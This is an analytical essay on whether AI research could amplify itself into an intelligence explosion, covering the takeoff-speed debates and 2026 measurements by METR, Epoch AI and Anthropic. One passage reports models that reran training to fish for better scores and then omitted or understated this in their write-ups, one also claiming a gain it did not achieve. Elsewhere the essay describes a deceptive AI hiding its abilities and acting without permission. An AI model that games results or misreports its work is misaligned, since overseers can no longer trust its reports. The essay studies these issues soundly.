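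Bottlenecks could also prevent an explosion. A process can't run faster than its slowest necessary part, so an explosion requires every such part to speed up. Some algorithms, such as those for searching, have little room left for improvement, and supply chains can't quickly deliver a thousand times as much. Hardware also faces physical limits, since transistors are now only about ten atoms across and chips have become hard to cool. The price of a semiconductor plant has also soared.

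Finally, Thorstad extends Felten's point about chess to Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential increases in computing power have also brought only linear gains in performance. He argues that intelligence therefore grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on a chip has risen 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he finds it implausible that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent. He asks defenders of the Singularity who would claim this to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why that kind of intelligence should make a machine proportionately better at designing other machines.

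An explosion needs returns to stay high over many rounds of improvement and every bottleneck to be overcome in time, so any single failure could stop it.

Thorstad also finds the defenders' positive arguments insufficient. Chalmers relies on a single comparison between Turing and an average person, from a time when good ideas in computing were easy to find. The difference between them may not be one of intelligence, since some of Turing's colleagues could have been cleverer than he was but worse at designing machines.

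In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relies more directly on the past. He calculates a system's speed of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If intelligence has doubled every 18 months under constant human effort, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once the system supplies the effort itself, also in proportion to its intelligence, its speed of improvement rises with the square of its intelligence, which is the case p = 2 and has a singularity.

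This argument does assume exponential progress beforehand. Thorstad rejects that assumption because transistor counts have doubled on roughly that schedule but intelligence has not. The assumption of constant effort is just as important. If effort also grew exponentially, the same record would support a lower p, and possibly no explosion at all.

### Replies to Thorstad

A commenter under the post replies that progress can still accelerate while ideas get harder to find, as it does in the standard model when r is above 1. The figures for drugs and crops show poor returns in those fields, which is a reason to start with a low estimate of r for AI. But the estimates for AI software are much higher than those for the American economy, and we can't infer from Thorstad's general point about harder ideas whether r for AI software is above or below 1.

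The commenter also thinks that the strongest arguments for an explosion don't depend on a measure of intelligence. They can start from the price of a year's work by a human researcher. If AI research lowers that price fast enough, the amount of research could grow explosively whether or not computers are 33 million times as intelligent as before. This answers the question about scales well, but the commenter accepts that it supports a weaker conclusion, since vastly more intellectual labour could be done without any minds vastly cleverer than people.

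Yudkowsky had already pointed out that an intelligent system will look for ways around a bottleneck, whereas uranium does nothing to counteract a control rod. He is right that a bottleneck in today's process need not remain one. But the system may not find a way around every obstacle, and a single unavoidable one is enough for Thorstad's argument.

Physical limits will eventually stop any explosion, so the important question is how far away they are. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient as it will be when AI takes over research. This range is speculative and rests partly on a comparison with how much a human brain learns in a lifetime. The cost of chip factories, which Thorstad emphasises, limits hardware but doesn't show that software has little room to improve.

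The commenter's reply to the demand for extraordinary evidence is less convincing. The commenter thinks it would not be extraordinary for Roodman's accelerating curve to continue, but the world economy no longer follows that curve.

Another commenter asked why the growth has to be sustained, since a few days of explosion might be enough. Thorstad answered that acceleration which soon ends produces something like the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. A few sudden leaps could do more, but anyone who relies on them is no longer arguing from recursive self-improvement. He is right that acceleration alone isn't enough, but the size of the rise matters more than how long it lasts, since seven doublings multiply capability by 128 whether they take a month or two centuries.

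Thorstad's case is therefore strong against anyone who is confident of an explosion because of Good's argument alone. It doesn't justify a very low probability that AI research will amplify itself for a time, because the most relevant estimates of r are close to 1 and could be wrong in either direction. Growth through many orders of magnitude is a much stronger claim, and an r of about 1.2 that falls as software improves gives it little support. To meet Thorstad's demand, defenders of that claim would need a record, from either a slow or a fast field, of AI improving faster than the research effort behind it, over many doublings and without a decline in returns.

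## Would a gradual approach be visible first?

An intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress, but AI might still transform the world gradually before one begins. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for such a gradual transformation in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. Weaker AIs should therefore have changed the world radically before anyone builds the very powerful one.

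Christiano turned this into a forecast about the economy. In what he calls a slow take-off, world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year.

One reason to expect this is that investors could profit from less powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through this argument online while discussing Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that would transform it, and collected six months of enormous profits. Christiano applies the same reasoning to the feedback loop, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

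### How slow is a slow take-off?

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, more than six times the present rate. If each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, the first one-year doubling begins only two years after the four-year doubling ends. Output in this model becomes infinite two years after that one-year doubling begins.

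Christiano expects AI research to speed up in a similar way. He told Yudkowsky that once AI has doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. His slow take-off therefore still leads to explosive progress, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that it is much faster than any mainstream view. He also gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

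History mostly follows the pattern he describes. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for exceptions, meaning times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. But this is a weak test, because the figures for early dates are rough guesses and nothing in the record resembles machines that do research.

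### "One hour earlier"

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful technologies have predecessors, but denies that the predecessors need to have much effect. To the question of whether there was an almost critical pile before Fermi's pile went critical, he answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." That pile produced no useful power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower. He thinks historians can always find a smooth curve that led up to an event, even if it surprised everyone.

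He makes the same point about self-improvement. Because multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 have such different results, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it.

However, the pile is a poor model of how useful an AI system would be just below the threshold. The pile had only a few stray neutrons to multiply, whereas AI would multiply the work of thousands of human researchers, who could not overlook a tenfold speed-up at k = 0.9. The explosion would come without this warning only if k jumped from a low value to above 1, perhaps between one model and the next.

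Yudkowsky bases his case for such a jump on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain machinery but nowhere near 10% of our impact. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. So at least one small change in the design of a mind brings a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers might find a similar one.

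Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for technology, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful, and would adopt such a change as soon as they found it. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it finally does.

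This is a good reason to expect fewer neglected opportunities in AI than in evolution, but a valuable change could still be hard to find. However, the chimpanzee argument rests on a single case, and even a sudden step in evolution took millions of years.

### Progress that the economy doesn't show

Christiano's forecast could also fail because world output is a late indicator of AI progress. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on its trend until AI abruptly ends the world, mainly because regulation delays the use of new technology. If approving a vaccine takes far longer than designing it, an AI that cuts the design time from a day to an hour hardly matters. Self-driving cars might still be awaiting approval when a much more powerful AI arrives and acts without permission. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities until it could use them safely.

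*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on regulators or deception. The AI-driven part of the economy can grow very quickly for years before it is large enough to affect the total. In the table, this part starts at 0.1% of the economy and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3%.

| Year | AI's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy during the year |
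|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |
| 8 | 84% | 129% |

AI's growth rate never changes in this example, but someone who watched only the economy as a whole would see little for three years and explosive growth five years later. Christiano's condition barely holds, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI's part of the economy grew fivefold each year instead, the two periods would overlap.

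Whether people would see a gradual approach therefore depends on what they measure. AI's own revenue would reveal this one from the first year.

### Many firms or one prototype?

Hanson expected AI to arrive as industrialisation did, which didn't happen on any single day. In Astral Codex Ten's account of his view, many people improve many technologies over decades, and each technology becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

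Reducing Suffering's *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* explains why adding up many parts smooths the total. If an economy has 100 equally important components and one doubles overnight, the whole economy grows by only 1%. AI progress would be smoothed in the same way if AI's abilities came from hundreds of separate tools made by different firms.

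The smoothing works only as long as the components advance separately. Good's argument is about a component that improves itself and all the others, so a jump in that component would spread to the rest. Hanson's picture is more convincing while AI consists of many specialised products than it would be once a single system can do most research.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a jump, came when a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. Christiano doesn't expect a similar jump in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars, because its leading firms will have found the easy gains. He adds that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

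Yudkowsky answers that most of the money may go to work other than the decisive project. The world spent vastly more on travel than the Wright brothers spent on their aeroplane, and vastly more on weapons than on the first atomic pile. Likewise, a small team outside the main effort could develop a decisive idea that a trillion-dollar AI industry had left alone. He doesn't claim that this must happen, but he thinks Christiano isn't justified in assuming by default that it won't.

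### How often does technology jump?

Both men could cite examples, but hand-picked examples can't show how common jumps are, so AI Impacts tried to count them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by offering a bounty. They then looked for historical data on related measures, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day.

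The project expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. The project calls a jump large if it is worth at least a century, and robust if it clearly departs from an established trend.

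In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that ten events caused large, robust jumps in a set of 38 trends. They included an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. Neither of the two AI-related trends, chess performance and image recognition, contained one.

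These figures support two different base rates. An average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any given year, or about 2% over twenty years, but large jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The chance over time is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will leap in the next twenty years. The share of progress is more relevant to whether AI will leap at some point on its way from human level to far beyond it, whenever that happens.

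Both numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched for jumps. Grace says the share of trends with a large jump could at best suggest an upper limit. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had about seven times as many large jumps per trend as the other measures.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also affects which ones count as large. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a hundred-year jump makes it 2.7 times as good. If it doubles every year, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by a 31-digit number, and even a ten-year jump would make it about a thousand times as good. A low base rate for large jumps therefore offers little reassurance in a field that moves as fast as AI. The same improvement also counts as a bigger jump if progress beforehand was slow.

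A jump can even be part of a smooth curve, because the researchers normally measured jumps against past trends extended as straight lines or exponentials. By that method, the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to build a larger ship.

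### Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equal to around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

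Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes this jump from the effect of critical mass, which explains why a single pile goes abruptly from quiet to active. Nuclear weapons were so much stronger than earlier ones because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical reactions, with no other energy source in between. Even if weapons had improved steadily from the discovery of fission in 1938 to 1945, each of those years would have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of progress. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so the history of the bomb is not a reason to expect AI to jump.

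The jump also disappears when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development costs. TNT cost roughly $10,400 a ton. These figures are rough, and an atomic bomb was also much easier to deliver than thousands of tons of TNT. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, atomic bombing had become ten times cheaper than conventional bombing by 1950.

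AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there. This supports Christiano, who expects smooth progress in usefulness, though not necessarily in every technical quantity. But nuclear weapons still went quickly from no cost advantage over conventional explosives to a tenfold one, in five years, and the bomb changed world politics before it became cheap.

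Crossing the Atlantic better illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that a smooth cause can have a sudden effect. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was about as fast as a good ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved in speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic crossing record. In 1919 an aeroplane flew the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop for the first time, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

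A forecaster could have seen transatlantic flight coming by plotting the range of aeroplanes, but not by plotting only Atlantic crossings. In the same way, AI might improve for years at most parts of research and then begin to work without people once it can do the last part. But an AI that can do half of a researcher's work already saves a lot of time, whereas an aeroplane with half the necessary range is useless for crossing an ocean.

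### One task at a time

Partial automation is the main reason to expect a visible speed-up before an explosion in AI research. Suppose a research project consists of consecutive steps, and AI does its steps a thousand times as fast as people. The project then speeds up as AI takes over more of the steps.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
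| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Research already runs ten times as fast when people still do a tenth of the work, so a visible speed-up would come before the explosion. But the remaining human steps increasingly limit its speed. When AI does 99% of the steps, the 1% left to people takes 91% of the time. Once AI takes over that last 1%, research becomes eleven times faster at once.

Christiano expects that by the time people leave a process completely, they will only have been improving its output modestly. This is plausible if AI can already do the last steps, just not quite as well. For example, if a laboratory's staff choose only slightly better experiments than its AI, the laboratory can let the AI choose and lose little. It's less plausible if AI can't do a step at all, or if the law requires a person to approve it. Yudkowsky objects that people did not drop out of playing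 Go this gradually, and neither did horses out of pulling vehicles.

Astral Codex Ten considers a more radical reply, that any AI that can do two thirds of groundbreaking research can do all of it. It rejects this because interns in some laboratories do much of the work and still need a brilliant professor for the rest. The other possible reply is that AI passes through all the intermediate levels within days. That would require a long stretch in which better AI brings no benefit, followed by a huge benefit, and Astral Codex Ten sees no particular evidence for this.

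The smoothing also depends on people using the AI they have. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a sudden take-off would be very likely if researchers refused to use AI to speed up their work, or were unable to, and then one day started.

Even a smooth approach can be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than its neighbours.

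### Who has been right so far?

In 2021, Christiano predicted a series of coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would speed up programming considerably before any explosion. This has happened, judging by the productivity surveys that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, although AI still can't run a laboratory alone. Christiano also expected AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year well before the end, while Yudkowsky thought regulators would block most of the profits. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026.

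But Christiano's numbers were much too low. He guessed that revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which gives at most about $320 million by the end of 2026. Coding tools would earn three times that even if they brought in only 1% of the revenue that Todd counted. Yudkowsky also did better on the one question they managed to bet on, giving AI a somewhat higher chance of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. These misses are weak evidence for a sudden take-off, since progress can be faster than expected and still be smooth.

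The record so far favours Christiano, but only modestly, because Yudkowsky's view allows for gradual progress right up to the explosion. Christiano has since suggested a way to score it, which assumes that, on the sudden view, the explosion was equally likely to begin during any of the six tenfold increases in AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. At $100 billion, four of the six have passed without an explosion, so someone who began with even odds should now favour the gradual view by three to one. Anyone who expects the explosion to come from a different kind of AI can reject this calculation, because the revenue of today's systems would then be weak evidence of when that kind will arrive.

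Yudkowsky expected an AI with truly general abilities to end the world soon after it appeared, and Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually across many industries. Neither described the situation in 2026, when AI systems write software and produce hundreds of papers of new mathematics, but most physical industries have changed little and world output still grows by about 3% a year. We can't yet use that growth rate to decide between the two views, because the revenue Todd counted is a little under 0.1% of world output. The AI part of the economy starts at roughly that share in the example above, where its effect on the total was barely visible for another three years.

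## Has AI research begun to amplify itself?

AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. A laboratory's progress can double because AI is helping or because the laboratory bought more chips, and most published measurements don't separate the two causes. Burtsev therefore warns against using the rate at which benchmark scores rise to judge whether AI research is amplifying itself. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the feedback loop more directly.

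### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known measure of speed is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

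In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five. But the 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left hard enough to tell the best models apart. By May, METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

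In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

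The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than this uncertainty does. With METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

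A fall in the doubling time from 197 days to 131 means that growth has become about 50% faster. A feedback loop could cause this, but so could faster growth in spending or a better training method. METR also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time, on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. However, AI did little of the research behind those models, so the comparison only describes the trend before a feedback loop could have had much effect.

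Even a hyperbola in newer data would be hard to interpret because, as Ord warns, a time horizon could become infinite without general intelligence doing so. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 50% time horizon is then 13.5 hours. Cutting the risk to 0.5% raises the horizon to 138 hours, and cutting it to 0.05% raises it to 1,386 hours. Yet the full hundredfold cut raises the agent's success rate on ten-hour tasks only from 60% to 99.5%, and it could happen without the agent learning to do anything new.

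Falling costs are another sign of rapid progress in AI. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves roughly every three months. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

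Cheaper AI strengthens the loop, since a laboratory can run more machine researchers on the same budget. But the price users pay also falls when chips improve or sellers accept lower profits. To estimate r, the returns to research, a forecaster would have to remove those effects and find out how much research the rest of the fall in price required.

### Can AI do the research itself?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments by giving them eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so the results depended more on judgment than on programming skill. They compared each model with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, and the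 models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If this result carries over to real laboratories, it weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power will hold back machine researchers. Machine researchers with enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a month would learn as much as a leading expert would from 2,300.

AI did less well on METR's tests of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One possible reason for the difference is that a model running an experiment gets a result it can learn from, while a model designing an evaluation gets no such feedback on whether researchers will find it useful.

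*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a whole research project. Each had to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training, with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

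Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI corrected for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

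These misleading reports reduce the gain from using AI, because people have to check everything the models produce. The models also had difficulty implementing ideas, not just coming up with them. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still failed to match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

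In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about this work, argues that most benchmarks miss such failures because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

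Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the two main models in Epoch AI's test. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. AI can choose good experiments within a defined task and write the code for them, but it can't yet be trusted to run an open-ended project from start to finish.

That is strong evidence against full automation but weak evidence about the threshold, since AI research could amplify itself while people still do part of the work.

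### How much of the gain gets through?

AI-written code helps build the next model only if developers test, accept and use it. Two studies of ordinary programming suggest how much of this code can go unused.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were apparently no worse than the old ones. However, a developer ordered to produce twice as many pull requests can split one change into two.

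A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. By these figures, about a sixth of the extra activity led to extra releases, and a smaller share led to software people wanted.

One would expect a loss of this size if coding is only part of the job. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed what a rise in code output implies about research at Anthropic. Suppose that programmers used to spend half their time on other work, such as deciding what to build, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work. Even if AI then writes code instantly, useful output can at most double. A 180% rise in coding activity is more than a doubling, so if these assumptions hold, some of that code was surplus, written because code had become easy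 to produce.

Neither study covers AI research, and the loss could be smaller there. An AI laboratory can often measure within days whether a change makes training faster, whereas a company may wait months to learn whether customers want its new software. But the studies do show that more AI-written code at a laboratory doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

### How much faster are the laboratories?

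Laboratories often ask their own staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) criticised this method in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The company's survey had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a lower figure more likely than a higher one, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

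METR then sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

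Unreleased models make a large difference to this estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone looking only at its public models could still argue. When METR included models from all developers, however, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

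METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought that causes unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

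Readers can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment is nevertheless the best public evidence that feedback already has a large effect at one company. It doesn't show that this feedback is above the threshold, because feedback below the threshold can also double the pace of progress before levelling off. Suppose r is 0.5 and people do the research. If research input grows by 50% a year, software improves by 25% a year. AI then takes over all the research, running on a stock of chips that also grows by 50% a year. Research input now grows with both the chips and the software,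 so software growth climbs to 50% a year and stays there. At that rate, research input grows by 100% a year, and with r at 0.5, software improves half as fast.

The same calculation for other values of r gives:

| Returns to research, r | Software growth with human researchers | Software growth after AI takes over | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% a year | settles at 21% | 1.4 times |
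| 0.5 | 25% a year | settles at 50% | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 40% a year | settles at 200% | 5 times |
| 1.2 | 60% a year | never settles | no limit |

Below r = 1, the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r), the same formula that gives the length of a chain of fissions in a reactor below the threshold. The table doesn't estimate r for Anthropic, which has not automated all its research, but it shows that a speed-up of 2, or even 5, is possible without an explosion. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising while the supply of chips and people grew no faster than before.

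Mowshowitz is more alarmed, writing that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that there are no clear bottlenecks. Extending the trend from 1 to 2 is risky because the same rise could be the start of an explosion or most of the way to a new steady pace. The lack of bottlenecks would be better evidence, because it concerns how quickly research gets harder. According to his summary, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding.

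Some of the debate after the assessment was about a different threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets levels of acceleration at which the company must treat the risk more seriously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning level. A laboratory can cross such a level while its feedback loop is well below the threshold for self-amplification, and society would still have less time to react to each new model.

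### The missing measurement

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to measuring the strength of the loop. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Without random assignment, the best researchers might have chosen the newer model, and their skill would then have looked like an effect of the AI.

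Cunningham and colleagues derived that the loop sustains itself if research effort doubles for every 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speed-up of 1.8 in METR's experiment would meet that condition if Fable 5 scored less than about 3.8 points above Opus 4.6. This assumes that all of AI research sped up as much as the task in the experiment, which is unlikely because METR chose a task with a clear numerical goal, the kind AI helps with most. The experiment was also only a pilot.

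Other proposals would cover more of the research process. Chan and colleagues (2026) want to track how widely companies use AI in research, how researchers spend their time, and how AI assistance affects later progress. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Repeated ratings would show which tasks still depend on people and could become bottlenecks. But they would not measure the strength of the feedback, since automating ten minor tasks may speed up research less than automating one task that delays all the others.

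Forecasters fill this gap with assumptions. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues built to forecast the automation of AI research, uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will take over coding. After that, its forecast depends heavily on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. The model needs an assumption about how much taste improves as AI does, and it treats a laboratory's taste as an average over its researchers. A few leading people probably matter more than an average implies, because they set the direction for everyone else. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI choose better together than either would alone.

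*TasteVal* measures one part of this loop and reports that efficiency doubled every three months. But that is how quickly taste improved over time, while spending and computing power were also growing. The loop depends on how much taste improves with each step of progress in AI, and how much the better taste speeds up the next step.

To find out whether AI research is above the threshold, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each new model speeds up research as a whole and how much more work the next gain of the same size takes. Dividing the first increase by the second gives Burtsev's reproduction number.

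METR's pilot is a first attempt to estimate the productivity figure. Outsiders can make only rough estimates of the added difficulty from public data, but the laboratories know how many people and experiments each of their improvements took. METR saw some of Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress during its eleven weeks there, but the company removed them, along with other evidence, before publication.
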